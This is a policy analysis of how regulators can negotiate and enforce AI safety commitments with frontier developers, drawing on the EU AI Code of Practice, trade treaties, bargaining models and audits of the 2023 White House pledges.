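The three-developer deal is what the economist Scott Barrett called self-enforcing. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he studied treaties that no higher authority can enforce, which last only if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. His main result was that when countries would gain a great deal from full cooperation, a self-enforcing treaty tends to attract few members or to achieve little more than the countries would have achieved without it.

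The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, did much better, and every country eventually joined. It took effect only after it had been ratified by at least eleven countries that accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop exporting to them. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett argued that these trade measures made membership attractive once enough countries were inside, because an outsider would lose access to most of the market. The threat to restrict trade was believable partly because producers in member countries gained when their governments shut out competitors.

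The five developers illustrate how the two rules work together. Suppose signatories share security warnings, and each gains 1 point for every other signatory. If three developers are already in the agreement, a fourth would get 5 points by joining and 4.5 by staying out, so it joins. The fifth then gets 7.5 by joining and 6 by staying out. But if only two are in the agreement, a third would do slightly better by staying out, with 3 points rather than 2.5. The threshold solves that problem because two signatures alone bind nobody, so an outsider gains nothing from them.

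Other factors besides trade measures helped the protocol succeed. Rich members paid for poorer countries to switch to other chemicals, and China and India joined after the members agreed to create a fund for this. Substitutes also became available sooner than many expected. The US government estimated that America would gain from cutting its own use even if no other country did, whereas a developer that signs alone in the example loses 2.5 points. An agreement on AI testing may therefore need stronger benefits for signatories than the ozone treaty did.

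Governments could come closest to a trade ban by buying models only from signatories, or by giving only signatories early warning of attacks. Purchasing rules would have to comply with legal limits on using one matter to apply pressure on another. Withholding security warnings might endanger the public, so a government may be unwilling to carry out that threat.

### How the EU wrote its code

The EU chose a weaker signatory benefit but backed its code with law. Article 53 of the AI Act sets documentation and copyright duties for every provider of a general-purpose model. Article 55 also requires providers of the most advanced models to manage "systemic risks". Companies can choose to use the code to show that they comply, but those that don't sign must still obey the Act.

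The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, invited participants on 30 July 2024. It appointed independent experts to chair four working groups, each due to meet for three drafting rounds. Participants could comment in the meetings or in writing within two weeks, according to the European Commission. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening session online. The Commission also invited developers to separate workshops with the chairs at every stage.

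Neither the regulator nor the companies wrote the first draft, although the regulator chose the people who did. An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, complained that developers made up only about 4 percent of the participants even though they would have to follow the code, and warned that other groups might take the text off topic. But developers had more influence than that percentage suggests. In February 2025 the drafters got at least another month to work in industry feedback (Kroet, 2025). The third draft stayed open for written comments until 30 March, according to the European Commission, and the final code appeared on 10 July. The duties took effect on 2 August.

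The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes three separately authored chapters:

- **Transparency** contains a form on which a company documents its model.
- **Copyright** sets out ways to meet the Act's requirement for a policy on complying with EU copyright law.
- **Safety and Security** describes how to manage systemic risks. It matters only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Its chairs, in a statement on a Future of Life Institute website, call it one way of meeting a subset of the Act's duties.

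Signing changes how a company proves that it complies. The table draws on the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

| | Signatory | Company that doesn't sign |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of compliance | Follows the code | Reports its own measures and explains why they are enough, for instance by comparing them with the code |
| What the AI Office looks at | Mainly whether the company follows the code | The company's own measures, probably with more requests for information and for access to its models |
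| Gaps soon after signing | The office assumes good faith and helps | No such promise |
| Changing its mind | Can withdraw at any time | Can sign at any time |

The European Commission promised signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty. These benefits are real but modest, and they matter most to a company that expects close inspection. They mattered less in the first year because the AI Office could not yet fine anyone.

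### Meta's refusal and xAI's single chapter

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He also said he shared European companies' concern that the rules would hold back the development of advanced models in Europe.

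Free-riding explains little of Meta's refusal, because Meta still has to obey the Act and gave up the easier way of proving that it does. The timing doesn't fit a bid for better terms either, since the final text was already out, although Meta may have hoped to influence how strictly the Commission would apply it. An objection on principle fits best, but Meta seems to object to this code, or to European regulation generally, rather than to commitments in general. It had joined the American pledges of 2023 and later signed the White House accord, neither of which was backed by a regulator.

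Two weeks later, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), xAI said that it supported AI safety and would sign the Safety and Security chapter. But it called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and said the copyright terms went too far. The Commission's page lists 21 companies as signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It lists xAI separately, with a note that the company must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

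Meta could have signed the safety chapter alone too. That it didn't suggests that copyright was not its only objection.

### What has changed since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can request information or access to a model, require a company to reduce a risk, restrict or recall a model, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says the Commission will normally begin with technical discussions and use these powers if discussion isn't enough. For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

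Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that on the eve of enforcement Meta still hadn't signed the code and Musk's company had still signed only the safety chapter. The AI Office had 145 staff, with 34 on its regulation and compliance team and 38 on its AI safety team. Closer inspection of companies that refuse to sign takes staff time, so the advantage of signing the code depends partly on the office's budget.

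The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests on 26 August. In one set, the Office asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. In another, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

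The Commission didn't name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the safety questions did not go to every developer because officials were already in close discussion with some. According to Mondaq, the copyright requests went to companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks. Some companies therefore seem to have avoided formal requests by cooperating, but a company can cooperate without signing, so this isn't direct evidence that signing helps.

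A developer weighing the benefits of signing can't count on being left alone after a safety incident. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, for more details of their recent incidents. It wanted to know how many there had been, how the EU was affected and what the companies had changed, which is reasonable enforcement.

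The Commission has published nothing showing that Meta has lost anything by refusing to sign. If the Commission demanded repeated access to Meta's models while accepting signatories' own reports, the next company deciding whether to join would see a much larger benefit in signing.

### Did separate chapters give away leverage?

Suppose the safety chapter saves a developer 2 points of legal work, while the copyright chapter adds a burden of 3. The developer would refuse the code if it had to accept the whole thing, but would sign the safety chapter alone, so separating the chapters gains a signature. If the copyright burden were only 1, the developer would accept the whole code if it had to take all or nothing. But if it could sign chapters separately, it would still sign only the safety chapter, and the regulator would lose a copyright promise it could have had.

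xAI's statement suggests that it was in the first position, although a company has every reason to exaggerate its objections. Its signature probably was a gain. There is also little sign that the option tempted others away, since the Commission mentions no exception for any of the 21 companies on its main list.

The regulator also gave up less than a negotiator of voluntary promises would have, because xAI still had copyright duties under the Act. The Commission can demand information about those duties and fine xAI for breaching them. The gain was also modest, because xAI would have had to manage systemic risks under the Act even without signing. Its signature mainly gave the AI Office an agreed standard for checking its compliance.

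If no law applies, a developer that skips a chapter has no duty on that subject. Developers could then skip the chapters they dislike, as countries did with trade agreements in the Tokyo Round. A regulator offering a purely voluntary code should therefore separate a chapter only if it can accept some developers not signing it. It could also reserve some of the benefits of signing for companies that accept the whole code.

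### Promises that depend on rivals

Some developers sign but reserve the right to do less if a competitor does less. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 says the company may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's framework treats some measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them. Anthropic's earlier policy also allowed weaker safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones.

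Anthropic went further in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, dropping its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

There is a reasonable argument for such a clause. In the example, a developer that signs alone loses 2.5 points, and if a careful company stops while a careless one continues, the public may be no safer. But in a close race every developer can cite a nearby rival as a reason to continue, and then nobody pauses. The developers' promise at Seoul to stop work had no exception for a rival's progress, but signatories can revise their approaches, so they can add one later.

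A condition can also encourage a developer to do more. If each of the five developers promises to accept testing provided that the other four do, the result is the same as requiring all five signatures, and a developer gains nothing by refusing. The clauses in company frameworks instead let a company weaken a promise already in force if another developer behaves badly. The company that would save money by weakening its safeguards also decides whether its rival's safeguards are comparable.

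A negotiator who has to accept a competitor clause can limit it by naming the rivals that count and having an outside evaluator judge their safeguards. The clause can also require the developer to notify the regulator before changing anything, and list the measures that must continue whatever rivals do. Security against theft is a good candidate for that list because it also protects the developer's own property.

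In September 2026, one developer's safety commitment led a rival to pledge the same. On the 12th, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, bringing in outside evaluators, without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted that Amodei was right, but his post did not commit xAI to doing the same.

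In the example, a developer that commits alone loses 2.5 points. If two commit, each loses 1, and if three commit, each gains 0.5. The real figures are unknown, and a company that moves first may gain enough in reputation to offset its loss. But the example suggests that once two companies have committed, a regulator may do more to keep them in by getting a third signature than by tightening the wording. Because each company made its own public pledge, the arrangement carries less risk under competition law than a contract between them would.

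### A model of promises backed by sanctions

A government could punish only developers that break a safety commitment and leave alone those that never made one. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) found that this can work better than punishing everyone who takes risks.

The model is a race between pairs of teams. In each round, a team either follows safety precautions, which lowers its payoff, or skips them and moves faster. The winner takes a large prize, but a team that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster that wipes out all its gains. Teams gradually copy the strategies of more successful teams.

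In one version of the model, careless teams move 1.5 times as fast as careful ones. If the risk of disaster is below about 33 percent, the teams as a group do better by taking the risk. Above about 78 percent, they choose safety without any rules. Between those figures, all would be better off if everyone were careful, but individual teams tend to neglect safety, so only this middle range needs regulation. A rule that punishes all risk-taking can also suppress it in the low range, where it is beneficial in the model, and a regulator may not know which range applies.

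In Han and colleagues' model, teams can promise each other to be safe. The promise takes effect only if both agree, and if one team breaks it, the other team or an outside institution slows that team down. A team that refuses to promise goes unpunished.

Under the model's payoff formulas, refusing can still be a mistake. If the risk is 50 percent, two safe teams earn about 51 points each per round, before any deduction for making the promise. A careless team facing a safe one earns about 76 and leaves the safe team with less than 1. But in the main version of the model, teams willing to promise take precautions only when the other side promises too. A refuser therefore can't free-ride, because its opponent is careless as well, and each earns about 38.

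These promises and sanctions led to more safe conduct in the middle range and less needless restraint in the low range than punishment alone did. The result held whether the other team or an institution did the punishing.

The model leaves out harm to people outside the race, which matters a great deal for frontier AI. In the model, a careless team that causes a disaster loses its winnings, but no one else is hurt. If outsiders could be hurt, a risk acceptable to the teams might be unacceptable to everyone else, and leaving refusers alone would be harder to defend. The mechanism also relies on careful teams dropping their precautions when a rival refuses to promise. That may deter refusal, but when it fails, the public is exposed to the risk from two careless developers instead of one.

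The sanction for broken promises is the most useful part of the result for a negotiator. The White House accord had no such sanction, so a company could sign it, ignore its promise and still get credit for signing.

### Regulating a developer's customers instead

A government that can't get a frontier developer to sign may turn to the companies that build products on the developer's models, such as makers of medical or banking software. Regulators already oversee many of these companies. But in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari found that a weak rule binding only these companies can make the final product less safe.

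In their model, a developer first builds a general model with some level of safety. A second company adapts the model and can make it safer. Each company pays for the safety it adds, and each further improvement is more expensive than the last. Safer products earn more revenue, which the two companies share. The government can set a minimum safety level for either company or for both.

An example with invented numbers shows how the rule backfires. Each unit of safety in the final product brings in 4 points, which the companies split equally. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. In the paper, the companies bargain over the split, but here it stays fixed.

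| Rule | Safety added by the developer | Safety of the final product | Developer's profit | Second company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Final product must reach 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Final product must reach 2.5 | 0.26 | 2.5 | 4.93 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 1.1 and final product 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.19 | 3.19 |

Without a rule, the developer invests in safety because a less safe product would earn less. Once the law requires the second company to reach 1.8, the developer can stop investing and leave that company to do all the safety work. The product then meets the minimum but is less safe than it was without the rule. In this example, any minimum between 1.5 and 2 has that effect. A minimum above 2 makes the product safer but leaves the second company with little or no profit.

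When the rules bind both companies, as in the last row, the product is safer and both earn more than they did without regulation. Each would have accepted the extra cost if it could have trusted the other to do its share, and the law requires both to do so. This is the best argument a regulator could make to a reluctant developer, although it depends on customers paying more for safer products.

Laufer and colleagues found the backfiring effect across a wide range of settings, provided that the developer would have invested in safety without regulation and the second company would have made a profit. But Tsoy (2026) didn't reproduce it in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, which models one developer supplying several competing companies. In that model, a minimum safety standard for either the developer or the companies it supplies raised investment in safety. Strict standards reduced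 profits, which might slow the use of AI or drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy attributes the different result to the earlier paper's simpler treatment of safety costs, competition and bargaining. His model covers ordinary errors, such as a travel company's chatbot giving bad legal advice, and excludes catastrophic risks.

Because the two models give conflicting results, a regulator should check whether rules for customers might backfire, but shouldn't assume they will. The risk is greatest when the required minimum is below the level of safety that products already reach and the developer could cut its own safety work without customers noticing. US states could have faced this problem under the June draft of the Great American AI Act, which let them regulate the use of AI but not its development. They would have had to rely on the federal duties to keep developers investing in safety.

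A state in that position might require hospitals and banks to buy only products built on models whose developers publish the results of outside tests. A developer that had refused to sign would then have to publish such results or lose those customers. The state's lawyers would first need to check that a court would treat this as a rule about purchasing rather than as regulation of AI development.

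## Setting the order of issues and making linked promises hold

Even when a developer would accept testing in return for a national rulebook, the two sides can lose the deal by settling its parts in the wrong order. If the chance of a statute, *p*, is 0.3 in the earlier example, testing and the rulebook together give the developer 5 points and the regulator 7, so both accept the package.

Now suppose they settle the rulebook first and it takes effect at once. The developer already has its 9 points. It would lose 4 points by testing, but only 3.6 on average from the possible statute if it refuses, so it refuses. The regulator has lost 3 points on the rulebook and expects to gain 1.8 by waiting, which leaves it with −1.2 instead of 7.

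Starting with testing doesn't work either, because the developer wouldn't agree to it without trusting the regulator to deliver the rulebook later. But the parties can safely discuss the issues one at a time if neither agreement takes effect until both are complete.

### What bargaining models predict about order

Economists usually study this problem with two players who make offers about how to divide two fixed sums. Delay makes any deal worth less, so a player may accept a smaller share to settle sooner.

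In Fershtman (1990), *The importance of the agenda in bargaining*, the players rank the issues in opposite ways and settle them one after the other. The order affects who gets what, and the players can end up with a deal when another would have been better for both. The model also assumes, as Tiedemann (2009) describes in *One Thing at a Time*, that neither player receives anything until both issues are settled and that chance decides who makes the first offer on each. Under these conditions, each player wants to begin with the issue it cares about less. For example, a regulator that cares more about testing than the rulebook would want to settle the rulebook first, while a developer with the opposite ranking would want to start with testing.

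Tiedemann changed one of these assumptions. In his model, chance decides only who makes the first offer, and the players then take turns. The first player now nearly always starts with the issue it prefers, and the result is not wasteful. The other player can concede that issue because it will make the next offer, on the issue it cares about, and the first player receives nothing until they settle both issues. Exceptions arise only when both players are patient and their rankings are fairly similar.

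Suppose that each player gets three-quarters of its possible value from its preferred issue, and that each rejected offer reduces the value of a deal by 10 percent. Under Tiedemann's formulas, bargaining over a package gives the player who makes the first offer 0.77 of its possible value and the other player 0.69. Bargaining over one issue at a time gives each player 0.75. The player who makes the first offer therefore prefers the package, but if neither knows who will go first, both expect to do better by bargaining over one issue at a time.

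The advice changes again if each agreement takes effect as soon as the players reach it. *Multi-issue Bargaining with Endogenous Agenda* (Inderst, 2000) studies this case for unrelated issues. In the working-paper version, Inderst found that the order affects the division even when the players are extremely patient. If they can choose how to bargain, they should usually choose packages, although long delays remain possible. Packages help here because a player that gives up a share of one issue can't otherwise be sure of getting something back on the next.

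In these models, both players know what every issue is worth. Busch and Horstmann (1999), in *The Game of Negotiations*, instead considered a buyer and a seller with one easy issue, whose value both know, and one hard issue, whose value only the buyer knows. If agreements take effect as they are reached, a buyer who puts a low value on the hard issue may first make a concession on the easy one. A buyer who puts a high value on it would lose too much from the concession and the delay, so the concession is evidence to the seller that the buyer's value is low. If nothing takes effect until the end, the players settle the larger issue first where order matters.

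Flamini found in *Strategic Effects and Incentives in Multi-issue Bargaining Games* that players can sometimes agree on the best order of issues. They may both want to start with the issue that matters most to each of them. If one issue is especially difficult, they can agree only on an order that postpones it.

Fershtman's and Tiedemann's models give opposite advice because of a small difference in who makes the offers, so neither reliably shows which issue a regulator should raise first. A more useful question is when agreements should take effect. In Busch and Horstmann's model, both sides prefer each agreement to take effect as soon as they reach it if the buyer would use the order of issues to reveal its value. But every agreement in that model benefits both sides, and nobody breaks one. The rulebook harms the regulator if it comes alone, so the regulator should not let it take effect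 first.

### The World Trade Organization's package rule

Trade negotiators have tested a strict form of package bargaining. Governments treated the Uruguay Round talks, which created the World Trade Organization (WTO), as a "single undertaking", so no part of the deal was final until they had agreed on all of it.

The rule let governments make conditional offers early. Poorer countries could accept new duties on patents and copyright in return for promises on textiles and farm goods, and withdraw their acceptance if those promises didn't come. But the United States and the European Community planned to leave the old trade agreement, so a country that refused the new package risked losing its guaranteed access to their markets.

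Governments used the same rule for the Doha Round, which began in November 2001. In July 2008 ministers met in Geneva to settle its main terms. According to Pascal Lamy, then head of the WTO, their positions had converged on 18 of 20 topics, but they could not agree on the nineteenth, a safeguard that would let developing countries raise tariffs if farm imports surged. The United States and India disagreed about when countries could use it. The provisional agreements on the 18 topics did not take effect.

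The package rule was probably only part of the reason. The WTO had more members than had taken part in the Uruguay Round, and China and India had become more important to any deal. Governments could sign trade agreements with a few partners instead. Above all, a country that blocked the Doha package kept its existing rights, so it lost much less than it would have by staying out of the Uruguay package.

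WTO members later negotiated some issues separately. In December 2013 they agreed on a treaty to simplify customs procedures, but in July 2014 India refused to let the treaty move forward without firmer assurances about its public food stocks. The dispute lasted until November, and the treaty took effect in 2017. A party whose consent is still needed can link an issue to something else even after the issue has been taken out of a package.

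A regulator can adopt only the useful part of the WTO rule. Testing and the rulebook can take effect only if both do, while other promises start at once. Incident reporting, for example, need not wait for Congress to displace state laws. The regulator can also let willing developers go ahead without requiring every developer to accept every term.

### When keeping the deal pays

Starting both halves of the deal at the same time protects the parties only on the first day. After that, the developer might keep the rulebook and stop cooperating with testers.

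The points in the example now stand for yearly gains and losses. If the developer keeps the deal, it gets 5 a year, which is 9 from the rulebook minus 4 for testing. If it skips testing, it gets 9 a year until the current grant ends and zero after that. We assume that the government notices the skipped testing and withdraws the rulebook for good when the grant ends.

Let *d* be what a point next year is worth to the developer today. If *d* is 0.9, a point next year is worth nine-tenths of a point now. Keeping the deal forever is worth 5 + 5*d* + 5*d*² and so on, which adds up to 5/(1 − *d*).

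If the government renews the rulebook every year, a developer that skips testing gets 9 once and then nothing. The developer keeps the deal if 5/(1 − *d*) is at least 9, that is, if *d* is at least 4/9 (about 0.44).

With a three-year grant, a developer that breaks the deal gets 9 a year for three years before it loses the rulebook. That is worth 9 + 9*d* + 9*d*², or 9(1 − *d*³)/(1 − *d*). Keeping the deal is better only if 5 is at least 9(1 − *d*³), so *d*³ must be at least 4/9 and *d* at least about 0.76. For a grant of *n* years, *d*ⁿ must be at least 4/9.

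| Length of each grant | Lowest *d* at which keeping the deal pays |
|---|---|
| Six months | 0.20 |
| One year | 0.44 |
| Three years | 0.76 |
| Ten years | 0.92 |
| Permanent | None |

With a permanent grant, the developer compares 5 a year forever with 9 a year forever, so no value of *d* makes testing worthwhile.

Few companies discount next year's money by more than half, so discounting alone would rarely push *d* below 0.44. But *d* also falls if the deal might end for other reasons. Suppose the developer discounts future profits by 10 percent a year and sees a 20 percent chance each year that Congress will scrap the arrangement. Its *d* is then about 0.73, which is high enough for yearly grants but not for three-year ones.

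Short grants also have a drawback. A developer that may lose the rulebook next year still has to prepare for state laws, so a yearly grant might be worth only 6 points to it instead of 9. The threshold then rises from 0.44 to 4/6, or 0.67. If the yearly grant were worth less than about 5.2 points, a three-year grant worth the full 9 would give the developer a stronger reason to keep its promise.

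The regulator can also cheat, by letting the rulebook lapse while the developer completes another year of testing. It then gets 10 points once and nothing afterward, instead of 7 points a year from the deal. By the same calculation, it keeps its word only if its own *d* is at least 0.3. An official who expects to leave office soon may have a *d* below even that.

An enforceable legal duty can make testing the better choice for the developer every year, even if the rulebook is permanent and the developer cares nothing about the future. This holds if the expected court fine for each year of skipped testing is more than the 4 points the developer saves. If the chance of being fined is only 50 percent, the fine itself must be more than 8 points. Even an expected fine of 2 points a year lowers the threshold for a three-year grant from 0.76 to 0.66.

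A three-year limit on preemption, as in the June draft of the Great American AI Act, gives developers some reason to behave well even if enforcement is weak. If preemption is permanent, compliance with the safety duties depends entirely on penalties and on officials willing to impose them.

### Putting more than one benefit at risk

A regulator can also arrange for a developer that breaches a commitment on one issue to lose benefits on several. Economists worked out this logic for collusion, in which companies cooperate to keep prices high. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) identifies conditions under which firms that meet in several markets can collude more easily. A firm that undercuts its rivals in one market may face retaliation in all of them. If the firms have more than enough reason to cooperate in one market, the surplus can support cooperation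 in another where the temptation to cheat is stronger.

Suppose the developer has a separate deal with the government, under which it reports attempted thefts of its models and receives warnings about hackers. It gets 4 points a year if it reports honestly. If it stops reporting, it gets 5 for one year and then loses the warnings.

| | Keeps its promise, each year | Breaks it, once | Lowest *d* at which it keeps its promise |
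|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for a yearly rulebook | 5 | 9 | 0.44 |
| Reports for warnings | 4 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Both, with one breach ending both | 9 | 14 | 0.36 |

If *d* is 0.4, the developer would skip testing when the deals are separate but keep both promises when they are linked. If *d* is 0.3, linking does harm, because the developer would report honestly under a separate deal but breaks both promises when any breach ends both deals. Linking two deals with identical payoffs makes no difference, since neither provides spare incentive to make up for a shortfall in the other.

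The link between a developer's promises and government warnings is weak if the developer expects the government to keep sending warnings for the public's sake, even after the developer breaks a promise. A regulator should therefore tie the developer's promises to benefits that it can withdraw safely, such as faster reviews or eligibility for contracts.

*Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* suggests that when each issue is worth little without the other, governments may do better to give the issues to separate, independent agencies than to link them.

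### Why a lasting deal can take longer to reach

The calculations so far suggest that both sides should want a long relationship, because future benefits give them a reason to keep their promises. Fearon (1998) pointed out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that a long future also gives them a reason to hold out for better terms.

In his model, two governments first bargain over which of two deals to adopt. Both prefer either deal to none, but they disagree about which is better. Each holds out until one gives in, and the delay hurts both. Once they agree, each can still cheat until the other notices and stops cooperating for good. A promise holds more easily if the parties care about the future, detect cheating quickly, gain little from it and lose a lot when cooperation ends. The thresholds for the rulebook are a special case of this condition.

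The same concern for the future lengthens the bargaining. If a deal will last for decades, getting slightly better terms matters much more than avoiding another month of waiting. In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 20 percent more than the worse one, and leaders discount the future by 10 percent a year. In the slowest case, the parties agree within a year about 63 percent of the time. With a discount rate of only 5 percent, that falls to about 39 percent by his formula.

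Fearon acknowledged that allowing only two deals was a strong restriction. If the parties can agree on a compromise between the two, they may settle at once, although delay can still occur when neither knows how badly the other needs a deal. The delay in the Doha Round fits his argument, since WTO rules last indefinitely, but there are other explanations for it.

His model also predicts that shorter-term deals are quicker to negotiate. A regulator that can't get a permanent agreement on audits might therefore propose a three-year one. But each renewal reopens the negotiation, and the side whose no-deal outcome has improved since the first agreement can demand more.

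Fearon also warned against judging enforcement only by the deals that parties negotiate seriously. Parties that expect any promise to be broken may avoid talks or sign something vague for political reasons. The 2023 White House pledges were vague in places, but a government in a hurry might have written them that way even if it expected companies to comply.

### How companies performed on the 2023 pledges

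Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked the eight pledges against what all 16 signatories had published. The signatories included Apple, which joined in July 2024. The researchers divided the pledges into 30 items, such as whether a company had outside experts attack its models to find flaws (red-teaming). A company got one point for each item its own documents showed it had done, and zero for the rest.

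The evidence extended to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every item, agreed on about 76 percent of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their coauthors. They excluded leaks and news reports, so companies controlled what could count in their favor.

The companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45.

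| Pledge | Average score | What the documents showed |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Fourteen companies got full marks |
| Public reports on models | 64% | All 16 described capabilities, but only five published safety evaluations |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Two showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a channel for sharing non-public information with the government |
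| Red-teaming | 35% | Eight used outside experts, and two covered every risk in the pledge |
| Using AI for major social problems | 35% | None met the item on helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 23% | At least ten scored zero |

The abstract gives 17 percent for model weights instead of 23. The difference equals the effect of scoring Palantir at zero or at 100 percent.

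These scores measure only public evidence of compliance. A company could protect its weights well and say nothing about it, especially if describing its defenses would help thieves. The companies had not promised to publish proof, except in the pledge on public reports. The high score for marking AI content is also misleading, because companies that made no audio or image models passed automatically. The eight that did make them still averaged 84 percent.

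Some pledges were too vague to score reliably. For example, companies had promised to protect children without saying how. Meta got the point for this pledge because it worked with child protection groups, although Wang and colleagues noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores also can't show whether the pledges changed anything. Every company described what its models could do, but would probably have done so anyway to sell them. The early signatories may have scored higher because the pledges matched what they already did.

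Even so, the results are a reason to doubt companies when they say they have complied. Meta claimed that releasing material to the public met its pledge to share information. Salesforce cited its rewards for finding security flaws but didn't say whether they covered its AI systems.

An earlier check by MIT Technology Review, in July 2024, relied on answers from six of the first seven signatories. It found progress on red-teaming and marking AI content, but less on sharing information. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven developers on safety more broadly, and none scored above a C+. Its grades cover much that the companies never promised, so they are weaker evidence of broken pledges.

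Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show it was met, fit each company's business, and require a public report, perhaps six months after signing. They praise a page where Anthropic lists each commitment beside what it has done. This makes checking easier, but the company still chooses the evidence.

### Writing the terms

The table shows how a regulator might write a deal on testing and the rulebook. The periods are only illustrations.

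| | Loose version | Tighter version |
|---|---|---|
| The duty | The developer will support independent testing | A named tester gets the release version of each covered model at least 30 days before launch |
| The start | State rules lapse on signing | State rules lapse for a developer when the tester certifies its first completed test |
| The end | The rulebook is permanent | Each developer's certificate lasts one year |
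| The proof | The developer reports its progress | The tester reports to the regulator within 14 days, and the developer publishes a summary |
| Changes | The parties will review the terms as needed | Either side can propose changes, but existing duties continue until both agree |

**Simultaneous delivery.** The certificate in the tighter version links the two halves of the deal separately for each developer. If the government could respond to a breach only by withdrawing the whole rulebook, it would also punish developers that had kept their promises, so it might decide not to act. Congress could instead write the statute to exempt a developer from state rules only while that developer has a current certificate.

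**Sunset clauses.** Yearly certificates under a permanent statute give a developer more certainty than a yearly vote in Congress, because renewal depends mainly on the developer's own conduct. They also keep the threshold in the example at 0.44. But if a developer can keep its certificate during a two-year appeal, the one-year grant becomes a three-year one and the threshold rises to 0.76. The statute could let the regulator suspend a certificate immediately for a missed test, with a quick hearing in case the tester was at fault.

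If the statute has an end date, the testing duties and the limits on states should expire together. The parties should consider who is likely to hold power on that date, since that side will have the advantage in the renewal talks.

**Measurable duties.** Someone outside the company should be able to tell whether it has met a duty without judging its intentions. For example, a duty to give a tester "at least 30 days" is easier to check than one to give "adequate time." But a developer could meet this duty by giving the tester 30 days with a version of the model that refuses most dangerous requests, so the duty should also specify what kind of access the tester gets. Publishing details of model security may help thieves, so a developer can show that evidence to a verifier in private and publish only the result.

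**Named verifiers.** The agreement should name the tester, or say who appoints one, who pays, and who takes over if the tester withdraws. It should also name whoever decides that a failure counts as a breach. The verifier doesn't need to catch every failure, but its detection rate affects whether the developer keeps the deal. If it detects a skipped year of testing only half the time, the developer keeps a yearly deal when *d* is at least 0.62 instead of 0.44. If it detects one skipped year in five, *d* must be at least 0.8. Increasing the verifier's funding may therefore help as much as shortening the grant.

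**A rule for reopening scope.** A settled issue should stay settled unless all parties agree to reopen it or something specified in advance happens, such as a serious incident or a new federal law. Without this rule, a developer could accept testing to get the rulebook, then offer to keep testing only in return for something new. Busch and Horstmann suggest that both sides may benefit from committing not to reopen past agreements, and note that in labor talks, it counts as bad faith for one side to reopen a settled issue. The Seoul commitments let a company revise its safety policy by publishing an explanation, so the company can reopen the deal alone.

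AI changes too quickly for a complete ban on new issues. The parties could meet every year to consider additions, and any new issue would need the consent of everyone it would bind. While they argue about a proposed issue, testing would continue and certificates would stay valid.

They also need to decide what happens if a court strikes down half of the deal. If the rulebook were struck down but testing continued, the developer would lose 4 points a year with nothing in return. If testing ended immediately, a successful lawsuit against the rulebook would also remove the safety checks. One compromise is to continue testing for six months while the parties look for a replacement, and to end the duty to test if they don't find one.
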